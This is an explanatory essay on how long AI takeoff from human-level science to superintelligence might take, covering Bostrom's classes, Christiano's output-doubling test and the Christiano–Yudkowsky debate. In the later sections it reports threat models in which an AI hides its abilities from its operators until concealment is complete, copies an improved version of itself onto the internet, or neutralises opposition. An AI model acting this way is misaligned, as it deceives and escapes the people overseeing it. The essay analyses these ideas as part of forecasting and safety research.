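# Slow versus Fast AI Takeoff: How Long from Human-Level Science to Superintelligence?

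## The two intervals in dispute

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The term also covers what happens to the world during that transition. Researchers disagree about how long the transition would take, and their categories range from minutes to centuries.

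The main reason to expect a fast takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

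This argument includes no estimate of how fast the explosion would be. Good thought it would "unquestionably" happen, a word that many have since challenged, as Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The argument also starts with a machine that surpasses every human at everything, which is already superintelligent before the explosion begins. Good's earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), fits the present dispute better because it requires only a machine good enough to work on designing a better one, and that machine could fall well short of superintelligence. Alan Turing had made a claim about time in 1951, but without a number. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as expecting that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

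The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, sorted the possible durations into three classes:

- Slow: decades or centuries.
- Moderate: months or years.
- Fast: minutes, hours or days.

Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable and expected any takeoff to be explosive. He granted that no past change of comparable size had happened at moderate or fast speed. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries.

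Bostrom's labels are now used in different ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, lists Bostrom's classes alongside a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could meet that definition and still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would class as moderate. The introductory site AISafety.info describes even the more gradual scenarios under discussion as taking years, not centuries. Much of the argument between "slow" and "fast" therefore falls within Bostrom's moderate class, so it is more informative to give a length in months or years than to use either label.

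### One timeline

Bostrom measures takeoff from a "human baseline", the abilities of a representative adult in 2014 with the information and tools then available in developed countries. He separates the question of when machines will reach that baseline from how quickly they will improve afterwards. Someone can think human-level AI is a very long way off and still expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately.

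The timeline can also be split at a higher milestone, AI that does science as well as a good human scientist. The first interval then runs from GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, to AI at that level, and the second runs from there to superintelligence.

Both intervals matter because two forecasters can agree on the date of superintelligence but expect different things before it. Suppose one forecaster expects scientist-level AI in March 2033 and superintelligence in March 2035, so her first interval is ten years and her second is two. A colleague agrees about superintelligence but expects scientist-level AI only in January 2035, so his second interval is two months. She expects people to have two years of experience with machine scientists before superintelligence arrives, while he expects them to have almost none. They may also disagree about how much AI too weak for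 original science will change the economy during the first interval.

### What counts as human-level science

The most usable definition of the middle mark comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger wrote of "STEM-level AGI", artificial general intelligence at the level of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. He first described it as AI with the "basic mental machinery" for reasoning about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. When a reader commented that this was ambiguous, Bensinger replied that the AI must get at least as much science done as a human researcher who adds original work of various kinds to one of the hard sciences. The system has to apply theories to real phenomena, use scientific ideas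 to design technology, and come up with new ideas that prove true and important. Experiments count too, including the physical work of operating equipment. The work need not reach Nobel standard. In this report, "par-human STEM AI" means a system that meets this definition.

Bensinger thought GPT-4 fell short of the mark because it lacked some of the cognitive machinery that top scientists use to advance knowledge, rather than having all of it and running more slowly. He said this was an overall impression from how different its outputs were from scientists' in many domains, and that he had no detailed model of how general intelligence works. He was also unsure whether GPT-type models would ever become as good at science as smart humans. Comparing a system's output with a scientist's is easier than comparing their machinery, since outsiders can check whether the system produces new results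 but cannot readily check what machinery it has.

Bensinger offered another test for the line, which is whether a system could eventually build a superintelligence. He thought top human scientists would succeed with enough time, but a million chimpanzees would fail even with billions of years, unless they evolved different minds in the meantime. He is mostly happy to count an AI as over the line if it would eventually succeed given time, data and infrastructure, though he calls the test neither necessary nor strictly sufficient. A narrow and rather dumb system that learns how to learn might in principle pass it.

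The definition is vague in ways that affect the length of both intervals. It is unclear which scientists the AI must match. Bensinger was unsure, and suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in these subjects. It is also unclear whether the AI must match one scientist or a whole field. Matching one productive theorist is a much lower bar than matching all the work of a chemistry department. A footnote to his post proposes a rival definition, AI that matches smart human performance in a specific hard science "across all the scientific work humans do in that field". He later softened this, saying that humans might keep a few tasks the AI could not match.

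A stricter reading of par-human STEM AI, which requires physical lab work as well as reasoning, moves that milestone later, lengthening the first interval and shortening the second. Superintelligence could even arrive first. If robotics turns out to be harder than reasoning, an AI might exceed every human at cognitive work while still being worse than human scientists at handling lab equipment.

AI research raises a related difficulty, because an AI could become good at it before it can do chemistry or materials science. Much of hard science needs a laboratory, whereas AI research mostly involves writing code, training a model, checking the scores and trying again. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that the first good optimiser of algorithms could work on its own source code as an abstract task and skip the "enormous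 extra hurdle" of dealing with the real world. Bensinger, by contrast, expects as a strong default that AI that matches smart humans across one hard science will generalise to all the others. Neither shows more than that his view is plausible. If the commenter is right, recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that makes better AI) could begin well within the first interval, and the second might be short partly because the acceleration had already started.

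AI systems can do AI research to varying degrees. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a useful tool that falls far below this point. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so this feedback makes its next improvements come only about 0.05% faster.

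### Where the second interval ends

"Superintelligence" has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense, given at the start, is close to Bostrom's 1997 wording, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala (2024) quote in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the word: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The strong sense comes from Bostrom's book, where a system first reaches a "civilization baseline", when it matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and becomes strongly superintelligent when it is vastly beyond that. (The wiki entry uses "strong superintelligence" to describe a machine's architecture, not its power.) Here, "superintelligence" without a qualifier means the weak sense.

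The distance between the two could be large. A machine can outthink any one physicist without outthinking all physicists together, with their instruments and division of labour. The time between these stages depends partly on chips, because the owner of a weakly superintelligent program can use more of them to run more copies. Bostrom estimates that, in the short term, doubling the spending roughly doubles the number of copies. Each copy costs far more if the program needs a supercomputer rather than a PC.

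Bostrom's takeoff starts earlier and ends later than the second interval. It starts when AI matches an ordinary adult, which is a lower bar than a productive scientist, and ends at strong superintelligence. A forecaster could consistently give ten years for Bostrom's takeoff and two or three for the second interval.

### Duration, continuity and locality

Whether takeoff is "fast or slow" combines three questions that can have different answers. Duration is how long the transition takes. Continuity is whether progress follows its earlier trend or makes large jumps away from it. Locality is whether one project makes the transition while the rest of the world stands still, or the whole economy makes it together.

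A measure of what goes into AI helps show how a short takeoff can be continuous, though people often treat it as if it had to be discontinuous. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model, and it grows when developers buy more or better chips. Algorithmic progress lets them reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute multiplies the two, so a developer with four times the training compute and algorithms that get 2.5 times as much out of each operation has ten times the effective compute. These inputs correspond to the investment, hardware quality and software efficiency that AISafety.info describes as growing exponentially.

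Suppose, using invented figures, that effective compute grows tenfold every year and that matching the best scientist who ever lived takes ten times as much as matching a competent working scientist. Let the leading system's effective compute be 1 on the day it matches the competent scientist.

| Months later | Effective compute | Growth over the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 21% |
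| 6 | 3.2 | 21% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 21% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 21% |

The system crosses the whole human range in a year, improving by the same percentage each month as it did before. Anyone could have predicted this by extending the earlier trend in a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

The crossing time in years is the logarithm of the width of the human range divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a thousandfold range takes three years to cross. If it grows by only half each year, even a tenfold range takes almost six. So two people who both expect smooth progress can still disagree a lot about duration, because they may differ on how wide the human range is or on whether the growth factor rises once AI joins the research.

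A long takeoff can also include a sudden jump. A new method might turn AI from a poor scientist into a competent one in a week, after which progress stalls for thirty years. Effective compute measures inputs, so its smooth growth does not guarantee smooth growth in what systems can do. A skill might appear only once the inputs pass some level.

There are also two pictures of how local takeoff would be. In one, as AISafety.info describes it, a single AI writes smarter versions of itself, each using its new abilities to write the next. In the other, companies earn money with AI and spend it on better AI, and the whole economy accelerates. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted the first picture. *Superintelligence 6* records his criticism of Bostrom's book, that a single project is unlikely to match the world's capacity quickly. Someone who shares this doubt can still expect a fast transition,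 with many firms going through it at once.

### What the time is for

The length of the second interval matters because it is the time people have to test systems more capable than themselves, correct what goes wrong and establish some way to govern the systems. Bostrom describes what each of his classes would allow. Over decades, people could try one approach after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties, and better solutions would make most earlier preparations obsolete. Over months or years, governments could use existing institutions and security systems but would have no time to build new ones, and a small group might keep the development secret. Over hours or days, people could rely only on preparations already in place, and they might not notice anything unusual until it was too late.

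Bensinger attributes much of the technical and political difficulty to this time pressure. With decades, he argues, people could try approaches, fail, learn and build political will. But he thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing par-human STEM AI, and plausibly within three months or a year, partly because he doubts that AI would land in the human range and stay there. He dates "invention" from when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year, so the five years may include only four with a working machine. His estimate is also of the time until catastrophe, which could come before superintelligence.

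More work may get done in such an interval than its length suggests. Bensinger notes that if engineers could run human minds as software at higher speed, five years might produce research that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. AI that speeds up research could similarly speed up AI testing, if people used it for that as well as for making the next system stronger. Legislatures and treaty negotiations would still move at their old pace.

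## Christiano's soft takeoff

Paul Christiano expects much of the useful warning to come early, while AI is still too weak to match a good human scientist. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that researchers who debate takeoff mostly agree on what a superintelligence could do and disagree about what happens before it exists. He expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives. He describes the rival view as one in which the world just before powerful AI looks much like the world of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

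He calls his own view "slow takeoff", though "soft takeoff" is a less misleading name.

### World output as the test

Christiano expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which is his test for a soft takeoff. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones.

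At a constant yearly growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 3%, close to the rate Christiano cited in 2021, gives a doubling time of about 23 years. If doublings of eight, four, two and one years followed one another directly, the path would look like this:

| Length of doubling | Yearly growth | Years since the start | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 8 | 2 |
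| 4 years | 19% | 12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 14 | 8 |
| 1 year | 100% | 15 | 16 |

If each later doubling also took half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them would fit into the sixteenth year. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth, the term Christiano uses for what he expects. Physical limits would end the growth long before it became infinite.

The fifteen-year path is an illustration, and a much quicker one can also pass the four-year test. Suppose output grows 3% a year until AI starts to matter, and then 8%, 14%, 24%, 40% and 100% over the next five years. Output grows by a factor of 2.14 in the first four of those years and doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff counts as slow. But it does not fit Christiano's companion prediction that output will double over eight years before it doubles over two. The first two-year doubling starts early in the third year, and output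 grows by only about 55% in the eight years before that. The companion prediction therefore requires a longer run-up than the headline definition does.

In a rougher illustration, Christiano expects AI powerful enough to produce, say, 50% yearly growth before AI powerful enough to produce 100%, and he puts the likely gap at "years rather than months or decades". Growth of 50% doubles output in 1.7 years, so even the weaker AI would imply an economy far outside the historical record.

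### The argument from slightly worse AI

Christiano starts from the claim that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in September 2021 and then debated Christiano. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he accepts this first premise but thinks it does very little to support Christiano's case. The premise establishes the order of events but not how much time separates them. Yudkowsky points out that there was an almost-critical nuclear pile about an hour before the first critical one.

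Christiano's second premise is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as an incredibly intelligent AI would. Yudkowsky calls this step invalid because a precursor can contain nearly all the ideas behind a later success and have almost none of its effect. He asks which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

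Christiano answered that his claim was about what earlier systems can do, and that he had no strong view about precursors containing 90% of the technology. If some prototype could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that system would have done it first. The Bitcoin example doesn't refute this version of the claim. But this version no longer follows from the truism that worse versions are easier to build, because Christiano would also have to explain why no wide gap in performance opens up between one system and the next.

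Christiano expects a soft takeoff because of competition. Many people want useful AI and will pay for it, so if a moderately better system would be very valuable, somebody will build it as soon as they can. He argues that if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could only transform it, and collecting six months of enormous profits.

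The same reasoning explains why he doesn't see AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, as much of a problem for his view. He thinks a jump like that comes when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. In 2021 he estimated that around $10 billion a year was spent on AI R&D and around $100 billion on computer hardware R&D. He expected something more like trillions by the time AI was changing everything, and in a field with that much money, people would already have found the cheap, large improvements.

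Yudkowsky replies that important prototypes often come from areas that receive little investment. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile cost little compared with what people were spending on transport and weapons. Even in a trillion-dollar AI industry, one group could spend $1 billion on a promising approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

Christiano's argument depends on powerful AI coming from well-funded, mainstream research. He expects this because the techniques that help with general problem-solving are also the ones used in ordinary products. His forecast about this one industry is plausible, but the record of other technologies can't show whether it is right. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from spending $100 billion on research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

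### Why he doubts a late jump

Researchers who expect a fast takeoff have proposed several mechanisms that could open a gap despite competition. Christiano usually replies that each would work weakly before it worked strongly.

A "secret sauce" is a key insight without which AI stays weak. Christiano thinks such insights are uncommon in the history of technology. He sees earlier applications of AI as the closest comparison, and those owed relatively little to any one insight. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include fission weapons and the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Christiano granted that transformers helped significantly but did not think the gain was huge compared with simply making models larger, and he admitted that he had few good graphs to support this. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which Christiano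 attributes to evolution never having selected chimpanzees for usefulness.

A universality threshold would be the point at which a system, given enough time, can keep learning on its own to any level of ability. Christiano argues that if crossing it brings enormous benefits, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to cross it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. In 2018 he believed that developers could already build universal systems but had not bothered because the systems would be very slow. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first general systems will be weaker than humans, but objects that this leaves open how long they would stay weak once somebody gave them a hundred times the computing power.

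Deployment lag could also keep output flat until very powerful AI arrives, because existing AI takes a long time to put to use, while very powerful AI might be quick to deploy. Christiano expects systems of intermediate power that take an intermediate time to deploy. Yudkowsky thinks most of the lag comes from regulation and bureaucracy, which better technology does not shorten. Flawless machine translation, for example, would leave most barriers to international trade and hiring in place. Christiano answered with a list of things AI could help produce (factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment) and said it was improbable that every jurisdiction would refuse to build them. His argument requires only that some large economies allow this, so his position seems easier to defend on this point, although world output would grow more slowly if only a few countries were permissive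 than if no country had such barriers.

Recursive self-improvement is the oldest proposed mechanism for a fast takeoff. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and even mediocre self-improvement would speed up research somewhat. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference changes the outcome. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001. In Christiano's picture, AI adds to progress that human researchers are already making. He expects AI to overtake them when it can improve AI about as fast as they can, and sees no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds.

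Christiano doubts that the last step to full automation will bring a sudden jump. If people had to approve every stage of a process that AI could otherwise run a thousand times faster, removing them would speed it up enormously overnight, but he doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. A firm can drop a human check as soon as the delay outweighs the check's benefit, so by the time people leave a process completely, he thinks they will be improving its output modestly and no longer slowing it down. He considers a hard takeoff very likely, however, if people are unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and one day that changes.

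Christiano concludes that all these mechanisms are consistent with continuous, accelerating growth. Yudkowsky complains that one could write the opposite essay, treating fast takeoff as the default and showing that no argument for slow takeoff refutes it. He has a point about the burden of proof. The replies show how a soft takeoff could happen despite each mechanism, but the positive reason to expect one still has to come from competition and the record of other technologies.

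### How long, in his own figures

By the 2021 debate, Christiano had a way to estimate how long the steep part of takeoff would last. He treated total output as x + y, where x is the output of human researchers and y is the faster-growing output of AI systems. While y is small, its growth barely affects the total. Once y equals x, the total starts to grow at closer to the AI's rate. From that point, he expected the steep part to last roughly as long as AI takes to become twice as impactful, which he put at about a year rather than weeks.

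He also described the acceleration in AI research itself. At some point AI makes the whole field progress twice as fast, after allowing for every real bottleneck. The next doubling of speed might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Continued forever, these times add up to twelve months. Elsewhere in the debate he mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months, which would add up to two years if continued the same way. No real process would complete either series, but the totals show the timescale he had in mind.

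Christiano does not use par-human STEM AI as a milestone, so applying his view to the two intervals takes some translation.

In the first interval, from GPT-4 to par-human STEM AI, Christiano predicts that AI will cause large and growing economic change before it can do original science at a human level. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a very significant speed-up in programming well before any catastrophe. He thought AI revenues would probably reach the trillions, with Google and its peers growing from perhaps 1% of the American economy each to 10–20% together. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

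The definition also requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the one-year doubling begins a year after par-human STEM AI arrives, at least three of the four years fall in the first interval. So unless the second interval is long, a soft takeoff by this definition requires AI to be changing world output on a large scale before it can match a good scientist.

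Christiano's figures suggest roughly one or two years for the second interval, from par-human STEM AI to superintelligence, though his 2018 wording is consistent with a few more. This assumes that the crossing point in AI research comes at about the same time as par-human STEM AI. If it came earlier, the second interval would be shorter.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than the word suggests to many people. Yudkowsky groups Christiano's essay with the arguments of Robin Hanson, whom he debated in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as having expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention building on another over decades or centuries. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's treatment of human evolution, but still describes his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view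 predicts.

### Two changes of mind

Christiano later revised his probabilities in response to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI might barely affect output until it was about to become transformative. He raised his probability that takeoff would be fast by his own test from 30%, when he wrote "Takeoff speeds", to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of a sudden leap had kept falling, to below 10%. He thought the 2030s the most likely decade for transformative AI.

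A small model in the reply shows why the boundary matters. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to one unit, which together with some ordinary growth slightly more than doubles total output, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

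Adding human output that grows 3% a year, and varying the growth of AI output, gives these results:

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 100%) | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | ×3.1 | slow |
| 3 | 97% | ×2.2 | slow |
| 4 | 49% | ×1.7 | fast |
| 10 | 12% | ×1.3 | fast |

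The boundary lies at a factor of about 3.2. Growth is smooth in every row, so a takeoff can be "fast" by Christiano's test without any jump.

When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year, which taken alone points to a fast takeoff. But he expected several things to slow growth below what the model implies. People and AI systems together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this complementarity, AI's weakness at long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. AI progress also depends on computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers does not double the results. And investment becomes harder to multiply once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

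He also had reasons to lean the opposite way. Few humans work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would accelerate once that labour matched millions of people, long before it matched billions. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said he would consider a slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind about that. The disagreement between these two, at least, is about the degree of complementarity, an economic quantity that people can study before takeoff.

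In 2023 Christiano also argued that AI revenue was already evidence about takeoff. His view implied that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth, while the fast view implied a smaller figure. Since supporters of the fast view did not name one, he spread their prediction evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six orders of magnitude. He guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year, two orders of magnitude above the bottom of the range. This would rule out outcomes to which the fast view gave a third of its probability, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion a year, the share ruled out would be two-thirds and the factor would be 3.

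A critic who expected a fast takeoff rejected the calculation. He argued that language models were not early versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a theory about AGI implied nothing about their revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed includes the claim that systems short of AGI won't transform the world first, so anyone who makes one must think the effect of those systems has a limit. I think Christiano is right in principle, though the factor of 3/2 depends on a distribution that he chose for his opponents. Someone who had always expected ordinary AI to earn $100 billion and then level off would learn nothing from the first billion.

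Fast revenue growth caused both revisions. It supports Christiano's claim that weaker AI will matter first, and it also makes it more likely that AI output will grow too quickly to allow a complete four-year doubling.

### Objections to measuring takeoff by output

World output could lag behind AI progress. New general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer forced firms into costly restructuring, and growth economists argue that such technologies may even lower output at first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems, however capable, may not have time to spread through the economy and double it. Yudkowsky goes further and expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

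Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds, avoids this problem by measuring capability. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. The drawback is that outsiders have to estimate what AI could readily automate, whereas they can look up output in published statistics.

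Christiano accepts part of the objection. He thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how much one values AI research compared with other mental work. He also thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI earns tens of trillions of dollars before it becomes transformative. If it earns only tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks the speed depends on how investors value its future.

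Daniel Kokotajlo objects that output is the wrong thing to watch, even if statisticians measure it perfectly. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time. A power-seeking AI only has to neutralise its opposition, which could take much less time than selling products to the whole world.

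Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to reverse this. World output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect and that the point of no return could instead coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

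He would judge a takeoff by conditions before that point: whether there are warning shots, how aware people are of the risk, how many powerful actors there are, how varied the AI systems are, and how strange the world has become. A takeoff could be slow by all these measures while output barely changed.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano remained unconvinced and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his position much. Kokotajlo's objection is stronger against the definition than against the view behind it, because weaker AI could transform politics, war and research without first doubling world output.

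### The word "slow"

Christiano headed one part of his post "Slower takeoff means faster progress" because he thinks AI will have a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further in the future, and the two sides also disagree about when superintelligence will become reachable.

Both statements can be true, depending on which date one holds fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a soft takeoff might transform the economy from 2032 and a fast one only in 2039, so the soft takeoff brings large effects sooner. But if someone who expects a fast takeoff also expects superintelligence in 2030, the large effects come sooner on the fast view.

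The word "slow" also suggests the wrong length of time. One early reader of the post said that "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades or centuries and society has had plenty of time to adapt. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. Some researchers prefer the terms "short" and "long" takeoff. These describe duration better, but people easily confuse them with "short timelines", which concern how soon powerful AI arrives.

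### What follows for safety work

If takeoff is soft, Christiano expects it to become obvious that AI will transform the world well before it could kill everyone. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety on capable systems, and policymakers would have time to understand what was happening and respond. But he expects all this to happen within a few years, in a world that is changing very quickly, and warns that people could easily fail unless they prepare. Safety plans should also assume that the world will already be in upheaval when the final systems arrive.

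Christiano still sees risk in a soft takeoff. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI, meaning failing to make it pursue what people intend, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Yudkowsky doubts that visible warning would help much. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses, and politicians never discussed many of the measures he considered obvious. He expects a similar response to alarming AI. This disagreement is separate from the one about speed, since someone could accept Christiano's forecast and still think governments would waste the time.

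A soft takeoff could make one part of AI safety harder. In a fast takeoff, a single safe AI might only need to be capable enough to stop dangerous ones from being built. In a soft takeoff, several very capable systems could exist at once, some of them unsafe, and the safe ones would have to compete with the unsafe ones while staying safe. Readers of Christiano's post concluded that neither case is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and a plan that works in several simplified scenarios is more likely to work in the real one than a collection of plans that each fit only one.

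## The case for a sudden passage beyond human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have all worked at MIRI, expect few of the early signs that Christiano predicts. They think AI could go from modest effects on the world to overwhelming power with very little in between. Christiano described fast takeoff as growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky rejects this description of his view in Yudkowsky and Christiano, where he says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

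He expects output to stay on trend for two reasons. The first is regulation and bureaucracy, which he also blames for deployment lag. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He suggests that a company with world-ending AI could also use it to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. The second is that the economy tends to pull output back to its trend after a disturbance, whereas an AI that builds its own advanced nanotechnology could leave the trend and not be pulled back.

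On this view, AI could still earn a lot of money. Christiano asked what Yudkowsky would expect to see if AI was a big deal in 2031 but nobody had built AGI. Yudkowsky mentioned self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and an industry of AI companions worth $100 billion, a sum equal to only about 0.1% of world output in 2021.

Bensinger thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing par-human STEM AI, and plausibly within months. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supports this with a premise he calls "High Early Capabilities". Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, he expects developers to scale the first such systems until they understand their own situation and could kill everyone if they wanted to. The premise doesn't specify the length of the second interval, but it implies that the systems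 won't stay at par-human level for long.

Responding to "Takeoff speeds" in 2018, Bensinger said that MIRI and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether AGI would be preceded by "proto-AGI" that was nearly as good in every strategically important way, rather than about whether takeoff would last months or years. He thought duration mattered more in arguments with mainstream sceptics, who might expect AI to take ten subjective years to leave human scientists behind, while he would expect two. Christiano and MIRI could therefore agree that this stage lasts a year or two and still expect very different periods leading up to AGI.

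### Why a slightly worse AI might do very little

In his main argument, Christiano assumes that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky objects that an AI with most of the ingredients of intelligence may not have most of the ability, that some effects on the world may require a threshold level of ability, and that nobody has experience with AI improving itself.

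Yudkowsky illustrates the point about ingredients with other examples besides Bitcoin. Unlike the first AlphaFold, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing other methods. He also imagines a system that doesn't work until somebody tells its developers about one training technique. Christiano replied that this will happen all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones. His reply seems right for techniques that everyone in the field knows about, but it is weaker for techniques that nobody has discovered yet.

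Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold in the world is concealment. An AI that wants something its operators would forbid has good reason to behave well and wait while it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, but it can act once it is certain that it can hide everything. A small gain in ability then completely changes its behaviour, and the operators may even have taken its earlier caution as a sign of good character. A developer might also hide its progress, because demonstrating an AI that could almost design working nanofactories would bring unwelcome attention without giving the developer the means to save the world.

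These examples show how smooth progress could have abrupt results, but concealment matters only for an AI that already has aims its operators would reject. It doesn't explain why obedient AI systems would fail to transform the economy first. Yudkowsky relies on his claims about regulation to explain that.

Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement is different from anything people have done, because people cannot read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. In one scenario he sketches, a company uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, and it helps somewhat with building smaller AIs. The company then sets the next version to work on improving itself and gets a substantially better designer of AI. The excited developers give the project ten times the computing power, and the result is a deeply general system that hides its abilities and builds a better version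 of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky insists that his view does not depend on this story, which is only one way that a close precursor to such a system could have little effect.

Humans took 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. By analogy, he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to appear about a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it.

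His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction explains why there might be a threshold, but not why the change would be so quick. If each generation produces 1.001 times as much as the one before, doubling takes 693 generations, which is 29 days at one generation an hour but more than 13 years at one a week. A very fast takeoff therefore needs either short research cycles or a factor that rises well above 1.001, and both depend on how much computing time and experiment each improvement requires.

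Christiano wanted to compare the speed of AI's contribution to research with the speed of human researchers. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure "real actual AI progress" at all. Christiano suggested measuring how fast a fixed task's computing requirements fall. Yudkowsky replied that this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

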